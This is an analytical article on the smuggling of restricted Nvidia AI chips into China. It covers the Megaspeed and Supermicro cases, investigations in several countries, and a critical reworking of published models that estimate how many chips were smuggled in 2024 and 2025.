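Some restricted hardware has turned up at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre whose president, Kang Wei, is reportedly Alice Huang's husband. Bloomberg reported on loan documents from the site in November 2026, in a story carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack with 72 Blackwell chips as collateral. Shanghai Kezhan listed a Blackwell server and 32 H200 servers, which hold 256 chips at eight GPUs each.

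The documents therefore account for a little over 330 chips, plus an unknown number of Hoppers that a third company disclosed. That is less than 1% of the gap, but the documents cover only hardware used as loan collateral. Banks had good reason to check that the collateral existed, so these filings are better evidence that chips arrived than a dealer's offer is.

The link to Megaspeed is less certain. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai project as its own largest data centre. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware. The one rack its reporters traced by serial number came from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, and the H200 servers also had Gigabyte model names, whereas reports of Megaspeed's own purchases mostly involve Aivres.

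Customs records show one likely shipment from Malaysia. In May 2025 Kezhan received $11 million of goods at Shanghai's Pudong airport. The papers described them as "storage chassis" at $264,108 each, under a customs code for computing servers. That price is far too high for a storage chassis and close to that of an eight-GPU Hopper server. If they were Hopper servers, the shipment held about 42 of them, or 336 GPUs.

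This delivery is worth almost as much as all the diverted shipments that C4ADS (2026) found in trade data. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it would miss GPUs declared as storage equipment.

The Journal went further than Bloomberg, reporting that Megaspeed brought servers to Malaysia to serve Alibaba lawfully, and that some of them later went to a Shanghai technology company, Century Litong, in breach of US controls. Alice Huang and Kang had set up a joint venture that was a key shareholder in Century Litong until 2024. ETV Bharat's summary doesn't give the number of servers.

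Indonesia is the other possible route. Earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no GPUs. A senior Indonesian official described the search anonymously in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). He said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

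The jets cannot have carried much of it. A 72-GPU rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so 50,000 GPUs in such racks would weigh over 1,000 tonnes and take hundreds of flights. Smugglers could save weight by shipping only the GPU modules. The empty racks are consistent with that, but also with a data centre still waiting for its chips. The official did not give a number, and the police declined to comment on how many GPUs might have passed through the country.

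### The American inquiry

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian site late that year and the visit increased officials' concerns. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which said investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

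Also in June, BIS officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. Singapore gives the date as 24 June and says this was how it first learned that the United States was interested in the company, which Singapore had itself been investigating for four months.

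The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American exports. The other additions included Megaspeed's owner, its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, and Apex, the Alibaba unit, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing in Southeast Asia. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the listing.

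A listing is a much weaker finding than a charge. The government listed Megaspeed because it saw a significant risk that the company was involved in diversion, and it doesn't have to prove in court that any chip went to China. By early December 2026, no country had publicly charged Megaspeed.

### What Singapore and Malaysia say about Megaspeed

Singapore's police started looking at Megaspeed in February 2025 as part of the inquiry into false declarations that led to the Aperia charges. The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere other than the destination the companies had declared.

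On paper, Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, but she attended the American check in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Police interviewed her on the day of the check and impounded her passport. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded there was insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back.

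That outcome is weak evidence about where the chips went. The police were investigating whether one person had made false declarations, and they lacked the foreign records needed to trace the servers. The ministry says Supermicro gave "limited cooperation", and that Singapore asked American authorities for help at a meeting in July 2025 and several times from September, with little result. Supermicro told Reuters that it had always responded to Singapore's requests. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

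On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix and had seen no evidence of an offence under Malaysian law. Three days later the ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether chips that Speedmatrix imported had left the country, and whether any re-exports were lawful. The New York Times had counted more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, all before or just as the permit rule took effect.

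Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia. Customs officers are still checking the records, so his claim is hard to assess. The 2025 shipment to Kezhan carried servers, or goods priced like servers, from Malaysia to Shanghai, but the sender's identity is not public.

### Nvidia's account and the company's audit

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, after Bloomberg reported the gap, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The Malaysian ministry has since rejected this account of its visits, which it calls routine monitoring. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* quotes the ministry as saying it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix.

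Nvidia defended Megaspeed at the time. "Our visits confirmed the GPUs are where they are supposed to be," a spokesperson said in a statement published on 25 December in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier. The statement may have been accurate about the 86,000 GPUs Nvidia's staff had seen, but it did not mention that there were boxes they had not been allowed to open.

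Jensen Huang was more guarded when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so. He acknowledged that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China by other routes. Huang has strong reasons to hope that no proof exists, because he runs the company that sold the chips and has admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang. But his account of the blocked inspections hurt Megaspeed and undercut Nvidia's statement of a year earlier.

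Nvidia may have had more than one reason to stop selling to Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the list after it obstructed the inspections. According to the joint American statement, the decision came a month after investigators demanded Nvidia's records. Nvidia hasn't said whether the obstruction or the demand came first.

Megaspeed announced on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to count all its GPUs and review its compliance with export controls. The company has not said how many GPUs it owns or which models. If the lawyers can match about 136,000 GPUs to Nvidia's sales records, the gap will close. They would have to check the working machines as well as the labels, because smugglers can copy labels.

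## How did researchers first turn press reports into a number?

Megaspeed's lawyers can, in principle, count one company's GPUs, but a national total must include an estimate of the shipments that no reporter or investigator noticed. Researchers at two American think tanks began making such estimates in October 2023, when hardly any cases were known.

### The 2023 forecast

CNAS's guess for 2023, hundreds of chips and plausibly the low thousands, rested on thin evidence. Vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China had told Reuters they could supply small numbers of A100s, and a video on a Chinese site showed someone with four H100s. Grunewald and Aird (2023) had made much the same guess three weeks earlier in *AI chip smuggling into China*, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000 chips. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also contains the first version of the model behind the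 much-quoted estimate for 2024.

Grunewald and Aird estimated how many chips smugglers could get into China in 2025 if they operated on a large scale and Washington took no new measures against them. They considered two schemes. In one, shell companies each buy about 100 GPUs a year from Nvidia's distributors. Nvidia's website listed 21 distributors in ten likely transit countries. Grunewald and Aird assumed that 60% of them would sell to a shell company at any given time, that there would be 1.7 times as many distributors by 2025, and that each would have about three such customers. In the other scheme, smugglers run two real cloud companies, which each buy 8,000 GPUs a year and send 80% of them to China. Both schemes lose about 2% of the chips on the way.

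The median estimate for the shell companies was 1,500 chips, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190,000. The estimate for the cloud companies was 14,000, with an interval from 900 to 210,000. The cloud inputs multiply to about 12,500 (2 × 8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98), close to the published figure. The shell-company inputs multiply to about 6,300, four times the published median, so the code probably handles at least one of them differently from how the text describes it. This discrepancy matters little because the interval is so wide.

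Grunewald and Aird's overall estimate was 5,500 chips, well below the cloud figure, partly because they suspected that smuggling on this scale is harder than it looks. The CNAS paper's forecast was higher. It was later restated as an even chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024, again if smugglers made a concerted effort.

Grunewald and Aird got the number of distributors from a website and most of the other inputs from conjecture, as they acknowledge. None came from a smuggling case. Some of the conjecture has held up well. They expected smuggling through shell companies to add about 14% to the cost of an H100 before any profit, and a year later the Wall Street Journal found H100s selling in China for about 30% more than in the United States. An export-enforcement expert told them that the cloud scheme sounded feasible and could go on for years unnoticed. Prosecutors now allege a similar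 scheme in the Supermicro case.

### The 2025 model and its inputs

By June 2025 reporters had interviewed dozens of sellers, and Grunewald and Fist rebuilt the model around the reporters' findings. The new version estimates how many chips smugglers actually got into China in 2024, rather than how many they could have. Grunewald and Fist kept the cloud scheme but used larger numbers. They changed the shell-company scheme more, counting sellers in China instead of buyers abroad.

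| Route | Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Number selling restricted chips in China | 38 to 150 | about half to double the Journal's 70 online distributors |
| Vendors | Chips sold by each per month | 17 to 1,000 | press average at the bottom, large regular orders at the top |
| Cloud fronts | Number operating | 1 to 10 | at most a quarter of the cloud companies in four countries |
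| Cloud fronts | Chips ordered by each per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | small enough to stay out of the news |
| Cloud fronts | Share sent on to China | 40% to 99% | enough kept back to look like a working data centre, if anyone checks |

The range for vendors is fairly narrow because Grunewald and Fist's own search of Chinese websites found about as many sellers as the Journal had. They allowed for overcounting, since some advertised vendors may have nothing to sell or may run several online shops, and for undercounting, since the largest dealers may not advertise.

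The number of chips each vendor sells is a much looser guess. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply that an average vendor sells about 200 restricted GPUs a year, or 17 a month. They used that average as the bottom of their range rather than the middle because reporters had also heard of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The top of the range, 1,000 a month, is what a vendor would sell if orders in the hundreds were routine.

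For the cloud route, Grunewald and Fist counted roughly ten small and medium-sized cloud companies in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and assumed that no more than a quarter of them were smuggling. Their count didn't include Malaysia, although the broker William, Aperia's customers and Megaspeed all used it. They capped orders at 100,000 chips because ByteDance and Alibaba orders of about that size had drawn press coverage.

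Grunewald and Fist then gave a 75% chance that only the vendor route was running on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that both routes were. They assigned the remaining 5% to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which they represent with random noise spread over many outcomes.

### The vendor route by hand

In one run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer might draw 60 vendors selling 900 chips a year each, for a total of 54,000. In the next it might draw 110 vendors selling 4,000 each, for 440,000.

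The vendor route has only two inputs, so it can be worked out by hand. The calculation here assumes that both ranges in the table are 90% intervals and that both inputs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each input is then as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it, which suits quantities that could be wrong by some factor in either direction.

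The median of a lognormal variable is the square root of the product of its interval's endpoints. For the vendors, the square root of 38 × 150 is about 75. For the chips, 17 to 1,000 a month is 204 to 12,000 a year, and the square root of 204 × 12,000 is about 1,560. Multiplying the two medians gives about 118,000 chips.

To get the range, express each interval as a factor either side of its median. The number of vendors could be off by a factor of 2.0 and the chips per vendor by a factor of 7.7. Multiplying those factors gives about 15, which is too wide, because both inputs will rarely be at the same extreme at once. The squares of the logarithms add instead:

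√((ln 2.0)² + (ln 7.7)²) ≈ 2.15, and e^2.15 ≈ 8.6

So the 90% range runs from 118,000 ÷ 8.6 to 118,000 × 8.6, or from about 14,000 to 1 million chips. Uncertainty about the number of chips per vendor accounts for (ln 7.7)² ÷ 2.15², or about nine tenths, of the spread. The table compares the range with the published result and shows how it would change if one of the inputs were certain.

| Calculation | Median | 90% range |
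|---|---|---|
| Both inputs uncertain | 118,000 | 14,000 to 1,010,000 |
| Number of vendors known exactly | 118,000 | 15,000 to 910,000 |
| Chips per vendor known exactly | 118,000 | 59,000 to 235,000 |
| Both uncertain, with chips per vendor as a 95% interval | 118,000 | 19,000 to 750,000 |
| Published model, both routes | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |

Sending more reporters to count the shops in Shenzhen would barely narrow the estimate. A few dealers' sales ledgers would help far more.

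The published figures in the last row come from Epoch AI, which reused this part of the model and treats the volume per vendor as a 95% interval, not a 90% one. With a 95% interval, the hand calculation comes close to the published range even though it leaves out the cloud route. Grunewald and Fist give rounder numbers, with a median of around 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

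### How plausible is 1,560 chips per vendor?

The estimate depends heavily on treating the press average as a floor. If the average vendor sold only 200 chips a year, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000, and the median would fall almost to the bottom of the published range.

A good reason not to use 200 is that the model needs the mean across all vendors, which a few very large dealers can pull far above what a typical shop sells. Reporters are also more likely to meet shopkeepers than the people who arrange $100 million shipments. But the three large deals that Grunewald and Fist cite total only 9,200 chips. Spread over 75 vendors, they would raise the average by about 120 chips a year, not by 1,360. Reaching 118,000 chips through large deals alone would take about 49 orders the size of William's.

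The model's median of 130 chips a month lies between the dozens that most of the Journal's sellers claimed and the orders of 200 or 300 that one vendor described to the New York Times. That seems reasonable, but it is a compromise between a handful of sellers' claims, used as an average for the whole market.

Grunewald and Fist also draw one average volume per simulation run and apply it to all 75 or so vendors, so a high draw makes every vendor a large dealer at once. Epoch AI thinks this makes the range unrealistically wide.

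### What the cloud route adds

The same method gives the cloud route a median of roughly 70,000 chips, with about three front companies each ordering about 32,000 and sending on about 70% of them. In runs where both routes operate, the median total is about twice that of the vendor route alone. Combining 75 vendor-only runs for every 20 with both routes gives an overall median of about 140,000, close to the published figure. The vendor route therefore accounts for most of the estimate, and the cloud route raises the overall median by about 20,000.

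Some of that increase may be double counting. In the 2023 version, both schemes counted purchases outside China, so a chip could belong to only one of them. In the 2025 version, the vendor route counts sales inside China. If a dealer in Shenzhen sells servers that a cloud front bought in Malaysia, the model would count the same machines under both routes. The error is small only because the model gives the cloud route a low weight.

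In 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected cloud fronts to move about nine times as many chips as shell companies. Two years later, Grunewald and Fist gave the cloud route only a 20% chance of operating at all, because nearly all the press coverage was about vendors. That estimate seems low in hindsight, because the two largest cases to emerge since then, involving Supermicro's customer Company-1 and Megaspeed, both look more like the cloud route. Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips over two years, by Epoch AI's conversion. The 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed are 37% of what the company imported, just under the model's minimum of 40%.

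Neither case proves the weight wrong for 2024. Company-1 made most of its purchases after June of that year, and nobody has shown that Megaspeed's missing GPUs went to China. But reporters could find vendors through their advertisements, and cloud fronts have good reason not to advertise. So the lack of press reports about cloud fronts in 2024 was weak evidence that there were none.

Grunewald and Fist expect their approach to understate how difficult smuggling is, because they modelled only the ways it could succeed. That would make their estimate of 140,000 chips too high. In one place they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but their model gives only about a 60% chance of that, which fits their wording elsewhere, "more likely than not".

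The estimate also counts an A100 and an H100 as one chip each. Because Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, Epoch AI reports the model's output as 103,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 13,000 to 599,000. Epoch AI itself assumes an A100 share about half as large for the same year.

### The marketplace search

Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings on Chinese websites in late 2024, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s and seemed to support their model. They ran an automated search of Baidu Tieba and two large shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao, for H100s and H200s only, then checked each result by hand.

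The model does not use this figure, which rests on claims of stock that are hard to believe. The average server listing implied 1,200 GPUs, or 150 eight-GPU servers. The cheapest such server cost $300,000 in China that summer, so the average seller would have had at least $45 million of goods in stock while advertising on a web forum. Some sellers may have listed what they could order from a supplier, in which case several listings could refer to the same chips.

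The total also fits badly with the model it appears to support. If smugglers brought in 140,000 chips during 2024 and sellers still had 100,000 in December, about 70% of the year's arrivals were unsold. But the sellers who spoke to the Journal took advance orders and delivered within weeks, which suggests they kept little stock.

Grunewald and Fist distrust the figure because it could be too high or too low. Fake listings would inflate it. But large buyers can get a lower price and more reliable delivery by negotiating with someone further up the supply chain, so their purchases would never appear on a shopping site. Grunewald and Fist therefore use the search mainly as evidence that a market exists.

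They also mention a Chinese start-up founder who told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. This figure, the listings and the model don't confirm one another, because the founder was guessing, the listings cover goods on offer at one moment, and the model estimates a year's arrivals, including A100s.

### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

In 2026, the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria included smuggled chips in the newsletter's estimate of Chinese computing power. For 2024, Zakaria used Grunewald and Fist's median of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e, on the grounds that smugglers have little reason to bother with older chips. That is plausible, but it conflicts with Grunewald and Fist's model, which assumes a mix of chips. Using that mix would have lowered ChinaTalk's 2024 figure by about a quarter, to 103,000 H100e.

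For 2025, Zakaria ran a similar simulation, with inputs meant to reflect the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell and the Financial Times report of $1 billion in smuggled chips. The median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 176,000 to 565,000. Epoch AI puts the corresponding number of chips at 216,000, or 1.44 H100e per chip, so about 30% would be B200s if the rest were H100s and H200s. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells made up about half, which explains part of the gap between ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e.

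Before the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, the same simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e. Zakaria raised the lower bound on smuggling in response to the news, and the median rose by 72,000, or 30%. ChinaTalk presents the jump as a sign of how much one new piece of evidence can change the result.

It is debatable whether the median should have risen that much. An estimate of total smuggling is supposed to include schemes that nobody has found yet, so the total need not change when prosecutors uncover one. A discovery should raise the total if it is larger than the researcher had thought likely, and Zakaria probably had not expected a single customer to buy $2.5 billion of servers. But ChinaTalk describes the case as a plot to sell $2.6 billion of chips to China, whereas prosecutors allege only that "most" of the servers went there. A lower bound that relied on the full amount would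 be too high.

Adding the two years gives ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. The interval for 2025 is surprisingly narrow. It allows for an error of a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, compared with six to eight for 2024, although researchers did not know several times more about the trade in 2025. The Supermicro case partly supports a higher lower bound, but it is little help in setting the upper bound, because discovering one large scheme does not make it less likely that others stayed hidden.

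By contrast, the interval for the total, from 193,500 to 1,345,000, is probably too wide. Zakaria got it by adding the two lower ends (17,500 and 176,000) and the two upper ends (780,000 and 565,000). That is correct only if the errors in the two years are perfectly linked, so that a very low 2024 figure always comes with a very low 2025 figure. Some link is likely, since many of the same dealers were active in both years, but a perfect link is unlikely. Epoch AI combined the two years' chip counts differently and got a 90% interval from 191,000 to 1,012,000 chips, where adding the ends would have given 140,000 to 1,160,000.

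## How are known cases scaled up to a national total?

Grunewald and Fist based their estimate on what vendors sell, not on known cases. In June 2025 the known cases were little more than a few large deals reported in the press and the first arrests in Singapore. By the following spring, American prosecutors had brought five cases, and Bloomberg had reported the 50,000-chip gap at Megaspeed. On 29 April 2026, Epoch AI published a model by its researcher Isabel Juniewicz that scales up such cases to account for undetected smuggling and combines the result with a new version of the vendor calculation.

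The model counts the same chips at two points. Someone outside China has to divert every smuggled chip, and someone has to pass it on to a user inside China, so the number of diversions and the number of resales should be about equal. When a company imports chips through its own front company, Epoch AI treats the handover from the front company to its parent as the resale.

Keeping the counts separate also avoids double counting if the Financial Times' sellers and the Supermicro servers overlap, because the model averages the two counts instead of adding them.

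The assumption that each chip is resold once is weaker. Shops in Shenzhen often buy from bigger dealers, and a chip that one dealer sells to another appears in the sales of both. This double counting would inflate the resale count, which is the higher of the two.

### The list of known cases

The diversion count starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025. The table lists them by size, with the two smallest in one row.

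| Case | Chips | H100e | What the count rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's customer Company-1 | 80,000 | 141,000 | $2.5 billion of sales, half of the chips assumed to be B200s |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | imports minus the GPUs Nvidia found, 80% assumed to be B200s |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | $250 million of server purchases |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | $140 million of server purchases |
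| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | a broker's account to The Information |
| "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 | a broker's account to The Information |
| The $103 million vendor | 2,000 | 2,000 | a vendor's account to the New York Times |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | a plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | a criminal case |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | a criminal case |
| The Shenzhen merchant and the student | 66 | 21 | The Wall Street Journal's reporting |
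| Published total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The rows add up to about 159,000 chips and 280,000 H100e, so rounding probably accounts for the small differences from the published totals.

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the computing power, so mistakes in the smaller rows have little effect on the total. Pricing the Aperia and Li Ming servers at $35,000 per GPU instead of $25,000 would lower the H100e total by only 1.6%. The 1,600 chips counted for ALX are twice what its one known large invoice would cover at the higher price, but the extra chips add even less to the total.

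The Hao Global row has the firmest estimate. Press accounts and the dollar figures are consistent with anywhere from 1,700 to 4,500 chips, but Epoch AI takes 1,776 from the plea deal as the number believed to have reached China. That is near the bottom of the range, which suggests that most of the $160 million in the announcement was for attempted exports or goods that went elsewhere.

### From the list to a total

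Epoch AI makes three adjustments. The first accounts for uncertainty about how many of the chips in each case reached China. In each run, the model draws a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion for Supermicro and between zero and 50,000 chips for Megaspeed.

Epoch AI then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated allegations. Its median estimate is that 80% of what remains on the list really happened, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. Epoch AI set this discount before anyone had admitted any part of the Supermicro scheme, the largest case. Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 makes outright error in that case less likely.

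The last step divides the total from public cases by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that has become publicly known. If public cases cover one in four smuggled chips, the true total is four times the number in those cases. Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of about 25%, taking into account the rates it cites for other hidden crimes, which are 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

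Juniewicz expects a higher detection rate for chips than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually trace the earlier deals. In the Supermicro case, as far as the indictment shows, nobody intercepted the servers on their way to China, yet prosecutors can describe about two years of orders. A detection rate of 25% therefore does not mean that the authorities stop a quarter of shipments. The error bars also depend heavily on whether tax evasion is a good guide to chip smuggling.

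The whole calculation is short enough to do by hand, using the middle of each range.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, three quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, half of 111,000 | 55,500 |
| The other ten cases, in full | 28,000 |
| Chips thought to have reached China | about 190,000 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 for accuracy | about 152,000 |
| Divided by 0.25 for detection | about 606,000 |

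The published median for the diversion side is lower, at about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. One reason may be that the model also discounts the smaller cases, which the hand calculation counts in full. Halving all ten of them would lower the calculated total to about 560,000.

The detection rate may also explain the gap between the hand calculation and the published figure, because Epoch AI gives two versions of it. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, and a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. If the rate is lognormal, like the vendor numbers, its median is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's. Dividing 152,000 by 28% gives about 540,000, very close to the published figure, so the simulation may have used the wider range. Either way, the hand calculation is within about 15% of the model's result,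 which is close enough to show that nothing hidden in the code drives the result.

The model multiplies by 0.8 and divides by 0.25, for a net factor of 3.2. Every 1,000 H100e counted as having reached China in known cases therefore adds 3,200 to the estimate, and almost 70% of the result is scaling for undetected smuggling.

### Counting sales inside China

For the resale side, Epoch AI's model multiplies the number of vendors by the sales of each, as Grunewald and Fist did. Adding up known sales would not work because most of the reporting describes the market in general terms, such as how many shops claim to sell the chips and how many chips they say they can get. The named deals come to about 33,000 chips, of which 24,000 are Epoch AI's conversion of the Financial Times' $1 billion figure.

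For 2024 it reuses their range of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025 it uses a wider range, 20 to 200, because fewer reporters counted shops that year and it was unclear whether the market had grown or shrunk. The median falls from 75 vendors to 63, but the mean falls only from about 82 to 81 because the wider range has a longer upper tail.

Epoch AI also keeps the earlier range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for sales per vendor. In each run, its new model applies a shock common to the whole market, which moves all vendors' sales up or down, and then varies each vendor's sales around that shared level. The earlier model applied one average to every vendor in a run. Drawing a separate number for each vendor, with no common shock, would let the highs and lows cancel out and make the total look nearly certain.

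This choice narrows the interval, as Juniewicz intended, but it also raises the median. A few very large dealers pull the mean of that range up to about 2,700 chips, well above the median of 1,560. With one draw for the whole market, the typical total is 118,000 chips, as in the earlier hand calculation. With 75 separate draws, nearly every run includes some of the large dealers, and the typical total is about 200,000. The Epoch AI version must fall between the two. Some of the difference between its figure for 2024 and the earlier one therefore comes from the statistical method rather than new information about the trade.

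#### The H20 ban

The model splits 2025 into the months before, during and after the American restriction on the H20. For the ban, from April to July, it assumes that one vendor in a hundred can sell at a rate of 40,000 chips a year or more, compared with about one in a thousand under its ordinary range of dealer sizes.

The figure of 40,000 fits Gate of the Era, the Anhui company that sold close to $400 million of chips in those months. At the price per chip that Epoch AI uses for the Financial Times investigation, that is about 9,600 chips in three months, or roughly 38,000 a year. In a market of 63 vendors, a run would have about an even chance of including at least one dealer this big.

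The model also applies one random shock to all three parts of 2025. Without it, a high draw for one part would often cancel a low draw for another, and the 2025 estimate would look more certain than the 2024 estimate only because the model splits 2025 into parts. In nine runs out of ten, the shock multiplies or divides the year's sales by at most about 2.3. Juniewicz chose that size to make the two years equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale.

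#### Chips that never reach a shop

The vendor count misses companies that arrange their own imports. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, with a 90% interval from 57% to 96%, and divides the count by that share. This adds 22% to the total at the median share and would add 75% if the share were 57%.

The arguments for a high share are that China has an open market for these chips and that every known diversion case has gone through middlemen. The second is a little circular, since cases with more participants leave more traces and are easier to discover.

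The resale side comes to about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. As a rough check, the model's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, an average of 70,000 a quarter, which is about three times the 24,000 that the Financial Times traced during the ban. That ratio is plausible for a few reporters who worked from contracts and called their total a minimum. But sales probably ran above the yearly average in those months, in which case the reporters traced a smaller share.

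### How the two counts become 660,000

The medians of 530,000 and 700,000 differ by about a third, which is small compared with the width of the intervals. This agreement is only weak evidence that the methods are accurate, because the ranges are so wide that the two counts would overlap even if one method were wrong by a factor of three.

In each run, the model draws one value from the diversion estimate and one from the resale estimate, then averages them, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is about 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is surprisingly close to the resale figure, given that diversion has more weight.

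The long upper tails explain this, and also why the two-year median exceeds the sum of the yearly medians. They pull the median of the averages up towards the mean. The following calculation treats both sides as lognormal and independent, and assumes that diversion has 60% of the weight, a number not given in Epoch AI's report.

| | Diversion | Resale | 60/40 blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each side, and their weighted average | 530,000 | 700,000 | about 600,000 |
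| Mean of each side, and their weighted average | about 660,000 | about 890,000 | about 750,000 |
| Median of the averaged draws | | | about 660,000 |
| 90% interval of the averaged draws | | | 290,000 to 1.5 million |

The blend reproduces the published result almost exactly, so the actual weight on the diversion estimate is probably near 60%. Equal weights would give a median of about 680,000. Averaging also produces a narrower interval than either estimate has alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

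Epoch AI says it is "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, roughly the sum of the public allegations. Its own model supports slightly less confidence, because its interval starts at 290,000, which leaves a little more than a 5% chance that the total is below 300,000.

To estimate quarterly figures, the group divides the 2024 total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, assuming that smugglers could sell more as more chips existed. This puts about 18% of the year's arrivals (roughly 29,000 H100e) in the first quarter and 33% (roughly 52,000 H100e) in the last. The quarterly figures aren't based on counts of smuggled chips, so they aren't evidence of how fast the trade grew within the year.

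### The three estimates side by side

The table compares Epoch AI's yearly results with the two earlier estimates, using the figures in Epoch's report. Brackets show 90% intervals, and the last column is Epoch's median divided by the earlier one.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | Grunewald and Fist: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 1.24 |
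| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 1.30 |
| Chips, both years | the two combined: 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 1.23 |
| H100e, 2024 | Grunewald and Fist: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 1.54 |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 1.54 |
| H100e, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) | 1.47 |

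The new median estimates are about a quarter higher than the old ones for the number of chips and about half higher for total computing power. The gap is larger for computing power because the teams have different estimates of which chips were smuggled.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power for 2024 is 54% higher than Grunewald and Fist's. It includes 24% more chips, and the average chip has 24% more computing power (0.94 H100e against 0.76) because Epoch AI assumes a smaller share of A100s.

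For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate has a larger share of Blackwells than ChinaTalk's, so it averages 1.71 H100e per chip, compared with 1.44. It also has 30% more chips, and with 19% more computing power per chip, its total computing power is again 54% higher.

The evidence for the higher Blackwell share is decent but relies heavily on the two largest cases. The Financial Times called the B200 the most sought-after and widely available model during the H20 ban, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case name B200s. Most of Megaspeed's missing chips also seem to be Blackwells, but they may not be in China.

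The cumulative row is not quite consistent. ChinaTalk's 452,000 treats every chip from 2024 as an H100. With Grunewald and Fist's mix it would be 415,000, and the new estimate would be 60% higher, not 47%. (The report also dates ChinaTalk's article to April 2025. It must be from 2026, since it takes account of that March's Supermicro indictment.)

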